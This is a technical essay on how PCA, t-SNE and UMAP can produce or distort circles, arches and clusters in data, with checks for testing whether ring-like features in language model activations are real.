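We can check this by writing $j$ as $i-m$ and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because $g(m)=g(-m)$. The same calculation for a sine wave gives the same eigenvalue, so the components come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine gives a circle. When similarity falls steadily with distance, this slowest pair ($k=1$) has the largest eigenvalue, so it supplies the first two components.

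The plot can form a circle even when only neighbouring months are similar. Suppose each month has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months on either side and 0 with the other nine. Then $\hat g(k)=1+\cos(30^\circ k)$, and the first two components hold 37% of the variance and show a perfect 12-gon. June is equally similar to March and December, but the plot puts March closer to June than December, which is on the opposite side of the circle. If the similarity between neighbours is only 0.05, the plot has the same shape but holds 20% of the variance, barely above the 18% that any plane holds for twelve unrelated categories.

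For items on a line, the table of similarities still has constant diagonals (a Toeplitz matrix), but the last item is no longer next to the first. The eigenvectors are only approximately waves and no longer come in pairs. The slowest makes half an oscillation along the line, so it puts the items in order. The next makes a full oscillation, so it has one sign in the middle and the other at both ends. Plotting it against the slowest gives an arch.

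### A random walk looks purposeful

The arch appears even in a random walk, where each position is the previous position plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the time between them.

Let time run from 0 to 1. The centred table of inner products equals $-\tfrac12$ times the table of squared distances, after subtracting row and column means. A component $f$ has mean zero and satisfies

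$$-\frac12\int_0^1|s-t|\,f(t)\,dt=\lambda f(s)+\text{constant}.$$

Differentiating once shows that $f'$ is zero at both ends, and differentiating again gives $-f=\lambda f''$. The solutions are

$$f_k(t)=\cos(\pi kt),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad k=1,2,3,\dots$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1/6, so component $k$ holds a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the second component is an exact quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Higher components plotted against each other give Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two perpendicular oscillations trace.

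Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein published these formulas in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) and confirmed them on a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They wanted to understand the plots that researchers make by recording a network's parameters at many points in training and applying PCA to the path. For ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the path closely resembled a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that training passed through meaningful stages.

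The proof replaces the walk's matrix with a circulant one, which exactly describes only a walk that returns to its starting point. This doesn't affect the stated result, but it changes the plot. In a closed walk, the components come in pairs, the first two each explain 30% of the variance, and the plot is a circle. A random path that ends where it began can therefore look like a clean circular feature.

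*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the arch appears as the dimension grows. A random walk in 5 dimensions still looks random in its first two principal components, but in 500 dimensions it moves smoothly from left to right while dipping and rising once. The post also describes plots of a network's activations across layers. Researchers interpreted these plots as showing two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers. Many networks add each layer's output to a running total, so random updates alone would produce this pattern.

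### Horseshoes in Congress, genetics and neuroscience

Researchers in other fields encountered these curves long before interpretability researchers did. David Kendall described the horseshoe in 1970 while working on ordering archaeological finds by age. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and ecologists see it when the mix of species changes gradually with altitude or distance from water.

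In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) derived such curves for votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance $d$ between each pair of 401 members as the share of 669 votes from 2005 on which the two disagreed. Because small distances are the most reliable, they converted $d$ to $1-e^{-d}$, which levels off for dissimilar members. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances instead of coordinates. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

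Their model gives each member of a party a position between 0 and 1 on a left-right line, and each bill splits the members at a random point on that line. The squared distance between two members' voting records is proportional to the gap between their positions, as in a random walk. PCA on the raw votes would therefore put 15% of the variance on a second axis, even though the members differ only in their left-right position.

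With the converted distances, the first two components at position $x$ are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

apart from scale and a constant. Diaconis and colleagues stress that here the second is not a quadratic function of the first. The sine reaches its peak at $x=0.93$ and then falls, so the last 7% at each end of the line curls inwards. The real votes showed this too, with the most extreme members slightly inside the tips of the horseshoe. Diaconis and colleagues also cite a general theorem on matrices of this type, under which the first component rises along the ordering while the second rises and then falls. Apart from details such as the curl, the arch does not depend on the exact formula for similarity.

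The table compares the cases so far, with shares calculated from the formulas above.

| Data | Shares of the first three components | Second component against the first |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61%, 15%, 7% | Parabola |
| Random walk that returns to its start | 30%, 30%, 8% | Circle |
| Line with exponential similarity, as in the House model | 52%, 18%, 8% | Horseshoe with curled tips |
| Twelve months, similarity 0.5 between neighbours only | 19%, 19%, 15% | Regular 12-gon |
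| Twelve unrelated categories | 9%, 9%, 9% | Arbitrary |

From the late 1970s, geneticists drew the principal components of human gene frequencies on maps and interpreted the gradients and peaks as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008) that such peaks arise whenever genetic similarity falls with distance. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog note on the paper, reports that the same patterns appear in greenish warblers, whose populations form a geographical ring. The note adds that the migrations may still have happened, but that PCA maps are a poor way to detect them.

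*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) showed that a person's position on a principal component plot of genetic data follows from the average time since each pair of genomes last shared an ancestor. So two histories that give the same average times should give the same plot, even if one involved a large migration and the other only centuries of marriage between neighbouring villages.

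Neuroscientists often apply PCA to signals recorded over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from signals that do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023) name two causes in their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The signals can be smooth, as in the random walk, or the same signal can occur at slightly different times in different recordings.

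In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) applied PCA to 1,000 copies of one random vector, each circularly shifted by a random amount, and got sine and cosine waves. Across many random shifts, the covariance of two positions depends only on the gap between them, so the covariance matrix is approximately circulant.

Small shifts are enough. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, an appendix considers neurons that all carry the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, with neuron $i$ early by a small time $\tau_i$ and scaled by $a_i$. Then

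$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t),$$

and PCA finds a second component shaped like the derivative $z'$. There was only ever one signal. Plotting $z'$ against $z$ gives a closed loop if the recording begins before the bump and ends after it, because both are then zero at the start and the end. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* found derivative-like components in simulated neurons with random delays, and a horseshoe in the plane of the first two. The same problem could arise in a language model if someone tracked one latent's strength over many prompts in which the relevant word appeared a few tokens earlier or later.

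### Sinusoids from word statistics

All these cases depend on an approximate symmetry called translation invariance, which means that moving every item along by one step hardly changes the similarities. Park (2024) showed in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* that for physical systems on a regular grid with this symmetry, the principal components correspond to waves and the eigenvalues follow from a Fourier transform.

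Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same symmetry in ordinary text. If $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, they assume

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\tilde C\big(\text{distance between }i\text{ and }j\big).$$

For months, this means that after adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Counts from Wikipedia fit the assumption well for months and years.

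The theory concerns word embeddings, in which an algorithm such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a normalized table of co-occurrences. With the symmetry, Karkada and colleagues can solve for those eigenvectors. Positions run from −1 to 1, and association falls as $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$ with distance $\Delta$. A component with $k$ radians of oscillation per unit of distance then has an amplitude proportional to

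$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}} .$$

On a ring, $k$ takes the values $\pi$, $2\pi$, $3\pi$ and so on, each with a sine and a cosine, and the months form a closed loop. On a line, the frequencies fall between these values and the years form an open curve. With $\sigma=2$, the equations for the line are the same as those that Diaconis and colleagues solved for the House of Representatives.

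The predicted shapes appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, larger text embedding models and the internal activations of language models. When Karkada and colleagues plotted one component of the word embeddings against another, the years traced Lissajous curves. For 48 US states, which do not lie on a regular grid, the leading components varied in slow waves across the map.

The formula also explains why linear probes succeed on curved representations. A probe can approximate a straight line by adding up waves, as a Fourier series does. For a feature that varies along one dimension, the theory gives an upper bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of components.

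An experiment by Karkada and colleagues suggests that the circle of months depends on more than the month names themselves. They deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table for 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding May) still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues prove that the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so removing a fixed block of 144 entries barely changes them.

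### What the curve is evidence for

The similarities that PCA displays in these curves are present in the activations, since PCA only rotates the data and discards the smaller components. If December is close to January in a language model, a plot that puts them side by side is accurate. The deletion experiment even suggests that the ring reflects the season, which affects the use of many words besides the names of the twelve months.

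But the plot doesn't show that the model has machinery for circles, because word embeddings form the same ring. Each embedding is just a list of numbers for a word and computes nothing. A language model may learn the ring from word statistics and never use it, or it may then use it for calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues expect that models use such shapes, but their theory covers only where the shapes come from.

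The theory also leaves out context. "May" is both a month and a common verb, and a word embedding represents both with one vector. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the ring became more regular from layer to layer. The language model was therefore doing more than copying a fixed table of word statistics, although resolving the ambiguity might be enough to make the ring more regular.

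Even when a network certainly uses a circle, a plot of the circle doesn't show how the network computes its answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 58. In two different designs, the vectors for the numbers usually formed a circle in the first two components. One design added the angles of the two inputs, like moving the hand of a clock. The other averaged the two points and used the direction of the midpoint. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues told the designs apart by checking whether the network's confidence depended on the difference between the two inputs.

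Six components account for 95% of the variance of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the formula above, the first six components of a random walk account for 91%, so the curve's low dimension is unremarkable. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives better evidence that the model uses this subspace. When they removed it, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break.

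### Checks on a curve

Several simple checks can show whether smooth similarity is enough to explain a curve. They use only the average activation for each item, so they take almost no computation once those averages are available.

One test of a supposed ring compares the distance between the last item and the first with the distance between ordinary neighbours. On a real ring the two are about equal, whereas in a random walk of 100 positions the squared distance between the ends is about 99 times that between neighbours. The test needs distances from the full activation space, because an open curve can appear to close in the first two components. In the House model, similarity falls by a factor of $e$ over the whole line, and the tips of the horseshoe are 96% of the plot's width apart. If similarity falls by the same factor over 5% of the line, the tips are only about 28% of the width apart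 by the formulas of Karkada and colleagues, although the two end items have almost zero similarity.

The ring of 20th-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is an obvious one to check, because 1900 does not follow 1999 in the calendar. The model might place the two years together because it represents only the last two digits, in which case 2000 should land near 1900. If it instead represents the years as a line, 2000 should continue the curve beyond 1999.

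The next step is to test whether the second component contains anything besides the ordering, by fitting it as a smooth function of position and examining the residuals. If the component also distinguished war from peace, the years 1914–1918 and 1939–1945 should depart from the arch in the same direction. If the residuals are only noise, there is no reason to give the second axis its own interpretation.

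When similarity varies smoothly along a line, the first components should be slow waves and the higher ones faster waves, with variances that decline gradually. On a ring, each wave should appear twice. A flat circle would have no variance beyond the first two components. The three planes of the curve-orientation loop that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, and those of a closed random walk would hold 61%, 15% and 7%. Smooth similarity between neighbouring angles may therefore explain most of that pattern, including why the loop needs six dimensions.

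A different order of frequencies would point to another cause. In one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, consecutive numbers were 17 places apart on one circle, 3 on another and 44 on a third. Similarity that falls with numerical distance would favour a circle on which consecutive numbers were adjacent, so these circles must instead reflect the structure of the addition task.

Changing the sampling window can show whether an arch's turning point depends on that window. The first half of a random walk is itself a random walk, so running PCA on it gives a new arch that turns in the middle of the shorter period. If a researcher claims that something peaks in layer 16 of 32, they can repeat the analysis on layers 1 to 20. If the turn moves to layer 10, it reflects the choice of window, but if it stays at layer 16, it may reflect something in the network.

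The window also has to be short enough that items stay related across much of it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk with a pull towards the origin, which makes later positions depend less and less on earlier ones. With a pull of 0.0001 per step, the plots were almost identical to those of a random walk without the pull. With a pull of 0.1, the smooth curves were unrecognizable.

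A turning point can still be informative. In the comments on *The purposeful drunkard*, one commenter reported that when a process develops in stages, the turn tends to mark the midpoint of development, which may differ from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised caution. Another commenter suggested shuffling the data and comparing the eigenvalues, but shuffling also destroys the smoothness, so a plain random walk would look highly significant. A fair comparison needs artificial data as smooth as the real data.

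Smooth data can also hide real features. Suppose a random walk supplies 95% of the variance and a second property, unrelated to the ordering, supplies the other 5%. The walk's first three components account for about 58%, 14% and 6% of the variance, so the second property comes fourth and a three-dimensional plot misses it. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, addressed this problem in genetics by combining PCA with a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance. For activations, a simpler approach is to fit each coordinate as a smooth function of position, subtract the fit and run PCA on the remainder.

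## What t-SNE and UMAP plots distort

A three-dimensional PCA plot leaves out any property that ranks fourth or lower by variance. UMAP and t-SNE have no such cut-off, because they arrange points in two or three dimensions according to which ones are close together in the full space. They often reveal groups that PCA hides, but they can also turn noise into clumps and cut a ring open.

### How the two algorithms work

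Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The method turns distances between points into probabilities, both for the original points $x_i$ and for their positions $y_i$ on the plot. It then moves the positions until the two sets of probabilities roughly agree.

1. For each point $i$, give every other point $j$ a probability that falls with distance:
$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$
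2. Adjust the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point until the perplexity, $2^{-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}}$, equals a number that the user has chosen. A point with $k$ equally likely neighbours has perplexity $k$, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours that count.
3. Combine the two directions: $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points.
4. Define probabilities for the plot, using a function with a longer tail:
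$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$
5. Start from some initial layout and move the points step by step to reduce
$$C=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

Writing $d_{ij}$ for distances on the plot, the objective splits into

$$C=\text{constant}+\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log(1+d_{ij}^2)+\log\sum_{k\ne l}\frac{1}{1+d_{kl}^2} .$$

The middle term pulls neighbours together, and the last term pushes all points apart. Only the middle term contains any information about the data.

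UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) links each point to a chosen number of its nearest neighbours. The link to the closest neighbour always has full strength, however far away that neighbour is, and the other links weaken with distance at a rate the algorithm adjusts for each point. UMAP then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly sampled points apart. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack. Kobak and Berens (2019) explain in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that the two methods differ mainly in how they repel points. They found that UMAP layouts resemble t-SNE layouts with the attraction multiplied by about four, which makes groups more compact.

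### Sizes and gaps

t-SNE discards the size of an isolated cluster because each point has its own width $\sigma_i$. Stretching the cluster to ten times its size makes every $\sigma_i$ in it grow tenfold to keep the perplexity constant, so the probabilities within the cluster stay the same. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about the same size.

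Plots lose the relative sizes of gaps between clusters for a similar reason. A point ten widths away has a weight of $e^{-50}$ in the first formula, and a point twenty widths away has $e^{-200}$. Both are effectively zero, so doubling the gap barely affects the layout. Wattenberg and colleagues tried three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the plot showed the spacing fairly well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave the right spacing.

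### Clumps in noise, broken rings and false rings

A fixed perplexity gives every point some neighbours, even when no other point is especially close. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a round Gaussian in 100 dimensions. A typical pair of such points is about 14 apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is about 11.5 away. At perplexity 2, t-SNE pulled points towards these slightly closer neighbours, and the plot showed clear clusters. At perplexity 30, the points spread out evenly.

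Rings break because a break stretches few links, and links stretched far pull weakly. Suppose 1,000 points lie evenly around a ring, each with equally strong links to its 30 nearest neighbours, 15 on either side. Cutting the ring in one place stretches 120 of the 15,000 links, or 0.8%. In the formula for $C$, the pull along a link is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, which peaks at a distance of 1 and falls to 4% of that peak at a distance of 50. If the two ends start far apart with other points between them, they may never meet.

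Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 on a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotation and reflection.

t-SNE and UMAP can also break up connected surfaces. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, applied UMAP to a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. None of their plots recovered the flat sheet, and some settings split it into separate pieces. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, applied t-SNE and UMAP to a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, and both methods separated connected parts of the animal into false clusters.

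The opposite error, showing a ring that isn't in the data, matters even more in a search for circular features. Wattenberg and colleagues placed two groups of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, one group 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At perplexity 50, t-SNE drew the outer group as a circle around the inner one, although the outer points filled a 50-dimensional cloud and had no order around the centre. The circle did not appear at perplexity 30, so in this case a second setting was enough to show that it was an artifact.

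### The starting layout

The t-SNE objective has many local minima, so the plot depends on where the points start. Kobak and Berens measured this effect using 15,500 artificial points from fifteen Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions. The clusters were arranged in three larger groups. They compared a plot of the first two principal components with a t-SNE plot made at perplexity 30 from a random start.

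| What the plot preserves | PCA | t-SNE, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Share of each cluster's 4 nearest clusters | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation between original and plotted distances | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Placing the fifteen clusters at random would preserve 4/14 (0.29) of the nearest clusters on average, so t-SNE arranged the clusters no better than chance. It preserved individual neighbours much better than random placement, which would score below 0.001. When Kobak and Berens started t-SNE from the first two principal components, both large-scale scores improved markedly and the neighbour score did not change.

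Some biologists had credited UMAP with preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, traced this apparent advantage to the software's defaults, which started UMAP from an informative layout and t-SNE from a random one. When both started the same way, they preserved large-scale structure about equally well. From a random start, neither could lay out a slightly noisy circle as a circle.

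In 2026, researchers retracted a *Nature* paper on zebra finch song because its path-length measurements depended on UMAP's random seed. The paper had measured the shortest path connecting a song's syllables on a UMAP plot and reported that females preferred songs with long paths. Bulla, Sankar and Forstmeier, in *No support for honest signalling of male quality in zebra finch song*, repeated the UMAP step 20 times on the songs of 31 birds and estimated that 45% of the variance in path length came from the random seed. Among songs with equal numbers of syllables, the figure was about 73%, and the song with the longer path in one run had a 38% chance of having the shorter path in another. The original researchers then checked the artificial songs from their playback experiment and found two of the song pairs reliable only 35% and 75% of the time, according to Retraction Watch's *Critics of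 birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction*.

### The dispute in single-cell genomics

Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells rely heavily on these plots and have argued most about whether to trust them. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene space with its 30 nearest on the plot. The average Jaccard distance, the share of cells in either list that are not in both, was above 0.7, so typically fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. They also built a neural network that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures of distance between and within cell types, the elephant plot preserved the data's structure about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

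They also cite a theorem implying that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their original values would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure is for the worst case. A flat ring of 10,000 points, for example, fits in two dimensions with no error.

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected that it tested only distances. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's neighbours belonged to its own type over 90% of the time, against less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, against less than 5% for the other two. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have biased the comparison, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusion. *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure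 retention* (Herring and Lister, 2025) also defends UMAP, arguing that it preserves large-scale trends well.

Lause and colleagues are right that the plots are not arbitrary, but their evidence supports using them to find groups, not shapes. Suppose a plot showed the seven days of the week as seven tight clusters in random order. Each point's neighbours would belong to the same day as the point, so the plot would get a perfect score even though it had lost the ring. The order of the days depends on the distances between clusters, which both sides agree the plots distort.

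Both sides also advise against using the plotted coordinates for further calculations. They disagree about using the plots to explore data, which Chari and Pachter call counter-productive and Lause and colleagues endorse. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data.

### A fin in a language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to follow a small language model through training. The model has about 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They estimated each head's susceptibility for 260,000 tokens in context. This number is negative if small changes to the head's weights that harm the model overall also tend to make the token less likely, and positive if they tend to make it more likely. Each token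 in context is therefore a point in 16 dimensions, with susceptibilities rather than activations as its coordinates.

The UMAP plot shows a long body with a fin made of spaces and similar tokens. Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model counts spaces. They did not know of this structure before they saw the plot.

Wang and colleagues explain why they did not use PCA. The first component holds 95.2% of the variance and the second 2.6%. The next four hold 0.58%, 0.33%, 0.28% and 0.22%, so there is little reason to plot the third and ignore the others. In a plot of the first three components, the fin's tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the body. They infer that the fourth component or later ones separate these tokens from the body.

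This is a good argument against stopping at three components, but PCA can provide more. Sixteen components make only 120 pairs, which a person could look through in an afternoon. One could also run PCA on just the roughly 42,000 spacing tokens, so that the components reflect differences among them rather than variance in the rest of the data.

UMAP has an advantage for a first look because it can bring out a small pattern without anyone knowing which component holds it. The data spread about 17 times as far along the first component as along the fourth, but with 260,000 points, each one has many others at almost the same position along the first component. The smaller components determine which of these are its nearest neighbours. For the same reason, UMAP can magnify noise in the smaller components.

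To guard against distortion, Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any structure that did not appear in every plot. Fins also appeared for three more models trained from different random starts. They also showed, without UMAP, that the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens shift as the number of preceding spaces grows, which is the best evidence that the fin reflects something in the model.

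The account of how the fin formed is less certain. In the main model, a cluster of spacing tokens had separated from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it to form the fin. A similar separation occurred in only one of the other three models. Wang and colleagues trust large-scale features because they depend on which points are near each other, but the trefoil knot also broke at a large scale. They report no repeat runs on the same model with a different UMAP seed or starting layout.

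Distances in the original 16 dimensions could show whether the separation was real. At each checkpoint, one could measure the distance from the cluster's tokens to the nearest token outside it, and compare this with the spacing between neighbours inside the cluster. If the separation was real, the gap would be clearly wider than the spacing at step 9,000, and would close at later checkpoints.

The counting claim needs a different check because long runs of spaces are common in computer code, so the fin might partly separate code from prose. A regression could be fitted on code alone to predict the number of preceding spaces from the 16 susceptibilities, then tested on held-out code tokens. If it still predicted the number with the first three components removed, that would also support the claim about where the structure lies.

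### Using the plots to form hypotheses

For moderately sized data sets, Kobak and Berens recommend starting t-SNE from the first two principal components and combining a perplexity of 30 with a second perplexity of 1% of the number of points, $n$. They also raise the learning rate, which controls how far the points move at each step, to $n/12$ whenever that exceeds the default of 200. On very large data sets, too low a rate can break continuous clusters into pieces.

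Starting t-SNE or UMAP from a PCA layout can carry over the arches that PCA produces from smooth data. It also helps little with a ring that lies in the fourth and fifth components, because the ring's points overlap with no visible shape in the starting layout. Kobak and Berens acknowledge that their method can fail when the first two components miss the structure. Someone who already suspects that the structure lies in a particular subspace can avoid this by projecting the activations onto it before running either algorithm.

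Repeating the plot with several seeds and settings reveals many artifacts of a particular seed or setting, including the false ring at perplexity 50. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them, because every run adjusts for density in the same way.

UMAP's developers advised Bulla and colleagues to measure distances between clusters in the original space, and the same advice applies to rings. If a UMAP plot suggests a circle of weekdays, one can check whether the ring closes in the full activation space, just as for a ring in a PCA plot. One can then use persistent homology to look for the loop in that space, without using the plot.

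## Fitting a hypothesized shape to labelled activations

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP produce a picture in which someone has to recognize a shape. A researcher who already suspects that a model represents dates on a ring can test this more directly. They write prompts that mention many different dates, record an activation for each, label it with its date, and look for a linear projection that puts each activation at its date's position on the ring. Because the labels guide the search, this method can find a ring that accounts for only a tiny share of the variance, but it can also easily find a ring that the model does not have.

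### Circular probes

Engels and colleagues used labels to locate the ring of weekdays in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models did calendar arithmetic. They combined seven starting days with seven durations to make 49 prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and fitted what they call a circular probe.

1. At one layer, record the activation at the starting day's token for every prompt.
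2. Keep only its coordinates $z_j$ on the top five principal components.
3. Number the starting days $a_j$ from 0 to 6, and find the 2 by 5 matrix $P$ that minimizes
$$\sum_j\left\|P z_j-\begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi a_j/7)\\ \sin(2\pi a_j/7)\end{pmatrix}\right\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression and takes almost no computation. Engels and colleagues then used the probe to edit the model's activations, which is a separate test.

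Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five components to avoid overfitting, but for seven days this is a weak restriction. Suppose each day forms a tight cluster and all five components help to separate the days. Any assignment of numbers to the seven days, once centred, is a point in a six-dimensional space, and the probe can reproduce the part that lies in its five dimensions. Averaged over every possible order of the days, the probe would therefore explain 5/6 of the variance in the circle's coordinates, an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.33 for two components. The ring of starting days that they saw in the first two principal components, without using labels, is better evidence of a circle than the probe's fit.

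Zhong and colleagues used labels only after PCA. If $v_j$ is a principal component's value for the number $j$, out of $p$ numbers, they measured how much of the component a single wave accounts for:

$$\max_k\;\frac{2}{p\sum_j v_j^2}\left|\sum_j v_j\,e^{2\pi i jk/p}\right|^2 .$$

They averaged this over the first four components and called a network circular if the result was at least 0.995. With 59 numbers, this is a demanding test, because a random component would score about 0.14. Only 34% of their one-layer networks passed, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves. The test would be less demanding for days of the week, which have only three distinct frequencies, so a random component would score 0.61 on average.

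### Removing what is already known

A shape can also stay hidden because other variables vary more. In the calendar prompts, the model has to produce the answer day after the final token, but Engels and colleagues saw no ring of answer days in the leading principal components there. They found one with a method they call explanation via regression, which predicts the activations from known functions of the prompt:

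$$x_j=\sum_i g_i(\text{prompt }j)\,w_i+r_j .$$

The R² of this regression is the share of the variance that the functions $g_i$ explain, and the residuals $r_j$ contain everything else. A regression on layer 25 of Mistral 7B used one function for each starting day and one for each duration, equal to 1 when the prompt contained that day or duration and 0 otherwise. The first two principal components of the residuals showed a clear ring of answer days.

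Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for this ring. Across the 49 prompts, each answer day occurs once with each starting day and once with each duration, so subtracting the effects of starting day and duration leaves any effect of the answer day intact. Neither the regression nor the PCA used the answer day, so neither could have put the days in order.

Engels and colleagues then coloured each cell of the grid by the first three principal components of its residual, looked for stripes, and added a function to explain them. Diagonal stripes, for example, suggest a function of the answer day. Between layers 17 and 29 of Mistral 7B, a circular function of the answer day explained a growing share of the variance.

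Adding a function to a regression raises R² even if the function is irrelevant. Engels and colleagues added answer-day functions to the regression on each attention head's output to test whether individual heads encoded the answer. After fitting starting day and duration, 36 of the 49 degrees of freedom remain. The answer-day functions use six of these, so they would explain a sixth of the remaining variance even if the residuals were purely random. For one head in layer 22, R² rose from 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 expected by chance. For one in layer 28, it rose from 0.39 to 0.73, compared with 0.49 expected by chance. Correcting for chance supports their conclusion that heads before layer 25 do not compute the answer.

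### Comparing seven shapes

A circular probe tests a single shape, so a good score doesn't rule out the others. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, put several shapes through the same fit. A researcher specifies a shape by giving the ideal distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ between any two labels. The method then looks for a linear map $W$ that reproduces those distances, by minimizing

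$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2 .$$

Minimizing this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation with an exact solution.

1. Turn the ideal distances into target points $Y$ with multidimensional scaling, the method that Diaconis and colleagues applied to the House votes. Tiblias and colleagues keep three dimensions.
2. Centre the activations $X$ and fit $W=Y^{\top}X(X^{\top}X+0.1\,I)^{-1}$, a regression with a small penalty on large weights.
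3. Apply $W$ to held-out activations and compute the stress,
$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|-d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)^2} .$$

A stress of zero is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues tested the shapes on eight sets of prompts about time. Each prompt describes three people doing something at different times and ends with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the date, clock time, duration, frequency or year that belongs to the correct person. Three variants cover seasons, warm and cold months, and parts of the day. They mainly used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to three billion parameters, but also tried Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Across all shapes, layers and token positions, they ran more than 60,000 fits.

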